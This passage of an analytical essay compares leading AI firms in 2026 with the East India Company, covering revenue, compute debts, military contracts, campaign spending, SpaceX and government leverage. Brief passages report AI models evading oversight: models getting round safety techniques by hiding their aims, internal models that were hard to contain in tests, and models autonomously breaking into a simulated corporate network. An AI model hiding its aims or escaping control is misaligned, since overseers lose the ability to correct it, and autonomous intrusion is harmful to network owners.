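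Dividing the power could be harder with AI, because fewer people would have to agree to the transfer. After Parliament transferred the Company's European soldiers to the Crown, they forced the government to release them in 1859. A government that took over an AI firm could acquire its models and data centres as property. The engineers could resign, but that might not matter if the AI could do their work.

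Breaking up a firm does not necessarily help either. China split Alibaba into six parts, but all six still answer to the same government. Stanger makes the most direct attempt to divide the power by proposing to spread control among libraries, unions, congregations and other local bodies. She objects to private control and to secret government control, such as a US arrangement in which the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the government may see early. Her local systems might reduce people's everyday dependence on a few firms. But they would run under deliberate limits on computing power, so they could not defend anyone against an AI as far ahead as the one Cotra describes.

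## Which of the Company's powers AI firms hold in 2026

No AI firm in late 2026 could defeat its own government, which the firm in Cotra's scenario might be able to do. But the largest firms already have some economic, military, political and ideological power, the four kinds that the sociologist Michael Mann identified. The Company in 1765 is a useful comparison because it already had its trade and an army, and had just gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

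### Revenue without taxes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, earned $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up 1,300 per cent in a year, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It earned about another $17 billion in the next three months. Its run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculated that the two firms' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of the year. They think few companies of this size have ever grown so fast.

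The Company's income also jumped because it took over a province. By Clive's figures, it received five to six million pounds a year in 1769, about half of what the British government collected. Anthropic and OpenAI are much smaller relative to the US government, which collects more than $5 trillion a year. Together they earn about 3 per cent of that.

AI firms also have no power to tax. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Kahn points out that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The cultivators of Bengal had no such choice, and the Company kept up its tax collections through the famine of 1769–70. An AI firm that treated its customers so badly would lose them to competitors, at least while those competitors had models about as good.

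Anthropic's spending is much less flexible than its income. By November 2026 it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That total is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate. Anthropic must pay for some of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. The Company got into trouble in a similar way in 1772, when it owed money in London on fixed dates and could not sell enough goods to pay.

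Anthropic has a large reserve for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus, the document a firm must publish before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. The reserve came mostly from investors, so a government could not yet impose conditions in return for a rescue loan, as Lord North did in 1773. Other firms borrow more. Analysts expect the debt of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

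Anthropic also depends on data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to run its models, and has pledged these four firms at least $389.9 billion. Alphabet and SpaceX also train competing models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. The Company controlled its own forts and soldiers in Bengal, but Anthropic could not run Claude for its customers if its main suppliers cut it off.

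### Weapons contracts and cyberattacks

The Company had about 18,000 soldiers in 1763, and its officials in India could send them to war without waiting for London. AI firms have no soldiers, but they increasingly sell to armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI to develop military uses of AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By the end of August 2026, Pentagon staff could use models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through a single portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

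The columnist Gautam Mukunda, in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, writes that OpenAI works with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. He also cites reports that US forces used Anthropic's models in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. So far, military work has brought these firms more influence than income. Mukunda puts OpenAI's Pentagon contract at no more than $200 million, which was about 1.5 per cent of its yearly revenue in the summer of 2025.

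The military works closely with the four firms, according to contract records that a news outlet obtained by suing the government (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline an instruction (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The Company, by contrast, relied on pay, pensions and respect for caste to keep its sepoys obedient.

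In June 2025 the US Army made four men from the technology industry lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. They were the chief technology officers of Meta and the data-analysis firm Palantir, OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the AI firm Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier worked at OpenAI. Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* reports Dalrymple's view that this puts them, in one way, ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts. He seems to have overlooked Clive, who received a lieutenant colonel's commission in the king's army in 1755 while working for the Company. Clive also commanded Company troops, whereas the four men have no army of their own.

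The closest thing AI firms have to weapons of their own is software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted weakness, and an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

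Clive needed about 3,000 men at Plassey, and the Company had to pay them whether or not they fought. A firm with an AI model that can hack computers could attempt thousands of break-ins for the price of the computing. It could steal secrets or shut down services, but it could not occupy a town or collect a land tax. It would need help from people or a state to hold anything it gained.

### Campaign money and public services

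AI firms' executives and investors funded super PACs in the 2026 US congressional elections. These committees can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, and they spent $79 million across 68 seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among the main donors to Leading the Future, which supports light national rules that override state laws. The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

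*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who, according to Mukunda, had co-sponsored the bill the industry opposed.

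The committees mostly avoided close races after that. Sledge calculates that, a week before the November election, they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

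Mukunda thinks the spending may work anyway, because every politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against anyone who opposes it. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, similarly attributes the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress largely to fear. She shows that its main committee kept up a reputation for winning by backing favourites in safe races. Its candidates won all 74 of those, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races it entered. Fear is hard to measure, since a candidate who decides to keep quiet about AI leaves no record, but politicians have less reason to be afraid after the November midterms.

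The Company had people inside Parliament as well as money. Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the Commons held its stock or drew its pay in the 1770s, while Dalrymple says that about 40 per cent of MPs were shareholders. Neither figure shows how those MPs voted. As with the AI firms, the Company's allies wanted different things. The clearest difference from the AI firms is that the Company had its own territory to govern, whatever happened in Parliament.

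AI executives have minor official roles by comparison. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined G7 leaders at a 2026 summit. Mukunda says the leaders treated them like peers, but the executives were invited guests and could not make decisions for any government.

But public bodies rely on the firms' systems. According to Froman's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, Claude was the first major language model on the US government's classified networks. Governments outside the United States and China have fewer choices. By Froman's figures, the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for everyone else. Amazon has tried to reassure its European customers with a separate cloud service whose board and staff are European and whose computers are in Europe, but Amazon still owns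 it.

After 1765 the Company relied on the nawab's Indian officials to collect its taxes, and it kept the surplus. With AI the roles are mostly reversed, since a public official makes the decisions and a firm's software does part of the work. This gives the firm some influence over how an office runs, but no right to the office's revenue.

### A billion users

The Company had little ideological power in 1765, so it relied on the Mughal emperor's prestige. AI firms reach far more people than the Company ever ruled. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Meta and SpaceX own social networks as well as AI models.

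Experiments provide good evidence that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A firm could apply such methods to every user at once, and users might not notice. But the participants discussed politics with the models, and most people use assistants for other things.

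The firms have also had trouble persuading people to like them. The public turned against data centres in the same years that hundreds of millions of people began using AI. This suggests that people can use a firm's product every day without accepting its authority, much as the Company's subjects paid its taxes without accepting its authority. It doesn't show that assistants are bad at persuasion, since the campaigns for the industry's candidates relied on paid advertising.

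### SpaceX

SpaceX combines more of the Company's powers than any other AI firm. It launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service, and owns the Grok models and the social network X. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) describes three businesses, one of which builds data centres and rents out their computing power. Gerut gives the figures for July to September 2026.

| Business | Revenue | Share of total |
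|---|---|---|
| AI, including X and computing leased to Anthropic and Google | $7.56 billion | 52% |
| Satellite internet and other communications | $5.25 billion | 36% |
| Rockets and other space work | $1.77 billion | 12% |

These businesses support one another. SpaceX's rockets launch its satellites, and communications earned an operating profit of $2.37 billion, against $2.79 billion for the whole company. But the AI business needs far more money than that. SpaceX's capital investments were $19.6 billion in the quarter, more than its total revenue, and it planned to invest $35 billion to $40 billion in the next one. Its satellites pay for only a small part of its AI, and it has to get much of the money from investors and lenders.

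Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That year Musk refused a request to extend the service to occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He made a military decision that would normally belong to a government. The Company's councils in India made such decisions regularly, but they could also order an attack, while Musk could only withhold a service that another country's soldiers needed.

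SpaceX and the US government depend on each other too. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to end Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but took this back within hours. He had until recently led the Department of Government Efficiency, an official role that gave him a kind of access to government offices that SpaceX did not have. He lost that access when he left, whereas the Company's right to Bengal's taxes did not end when Clive went home, because it belonged to the firm.

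### What governments can make the firms do

The most complete test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Froman, the Pentagon set the firm a deadline in February 2026. It threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would in effect have let it commandeer the model, or to declare the firm a supply-chain risk, a label it had never applied to an American company. Amodei still refused, and the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

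The courts have disagreed about this. In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). In September, a divided appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that any American company could now face punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

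Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Anthropic as a supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. Parliament could not replace the East India Company in 1773 because no other company could govern Bengal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that an AI firm can refuse the state and survive, but that its refusal may change little if a competitor accepts the work.

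The government's general supervision of AI firms is much weaker. In September 2026 firms made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to a Reuters report that month, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the firms' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, on 31 January 2027.

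The Regulating Act of 1773 was stricter than the accord in at least one way, because it legally required the directors to show ministers what the governor-general reported. Under the accord, each firm hires its own auditor, and the firms have only promised to cooperate.

An auditor may also find it hard to see what is happening inside the firm. Nolan reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus to risks, including the risk that Anthropic could lose sight of its own operations because its models do more and more of its coding and research. Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, sometimes by hiding their aims. The Company's accountants in London had a similar problem with the ledgers from Calcutta, but they could compare the entries and find the missing sums.

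Shareholders are unlikely to restrain AI firms much. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's founders will keep control of it through a special class of shares and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust meant to guard its public mission. In 1765, the Company's shareholders could vote out the directors and overturn their decisions, though they often used this power to demand higher dividends.

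In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the firms' leaders. It is too early to know whether a judge will accept their argument.

### How closely competitors follow

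Competition probably restrains the firms more than any of these rules. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models are level on Parekh's scores, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The best open-weight models come from China, where the firm Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. A government or customer that falls out with one American firm can therefore find a fairly good substitute.

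These comparisons leave out the firms' unreleased models. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether one firm has moved ahead, whereas the Company's rivals could count its regiments.

### Which links exist

The table compares the links between the Company's powers with what AI firms have in late 2026.

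| Link | The Company after 1765 | AI firms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money pays for force | Taxes paid for its own army | Sales pay for models that can break into networks, but not for soldiers |
| Force brings in money | Its army won land that it could tax | Governments pay for military tools and decide how to use force |
| Government brings in money | It collected taxes from people who could not leave | Missing, because customers pay by contract |
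| Money buys political influence | It lent to the state and had allies in Parliament | Donors fund campaigns, with poor results in close races |
| Beliefs support government | It ruled in the Mughal emperor's name | Firms reach over a billion people but do not govern them |

AI firms have their own cycle, in which revenue pays for computing, computing produces better models, and better models bring in more revenue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as a faster version of this cycle, in which its models do more of the work of improving their successors. But customers have to keep choosing to pay, investors have to cover any shortfall, and other companies own much of the equipment. The Company's cycle had fewer points at which someone could refuse, because its soldiers could force people to pay.

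So far, governments have usually been the ones to combine economic and military power through AI. The Pentagon has the soldiers, Congress has the taxes, and the firms supply software to both. This arrangement is less a contest between states and firms than an example of Singh and Reuel's point that the two can strengthen each other. SpaceX is a partial exception, because it owns equipment that armies need during a war and can refuse to provide it.
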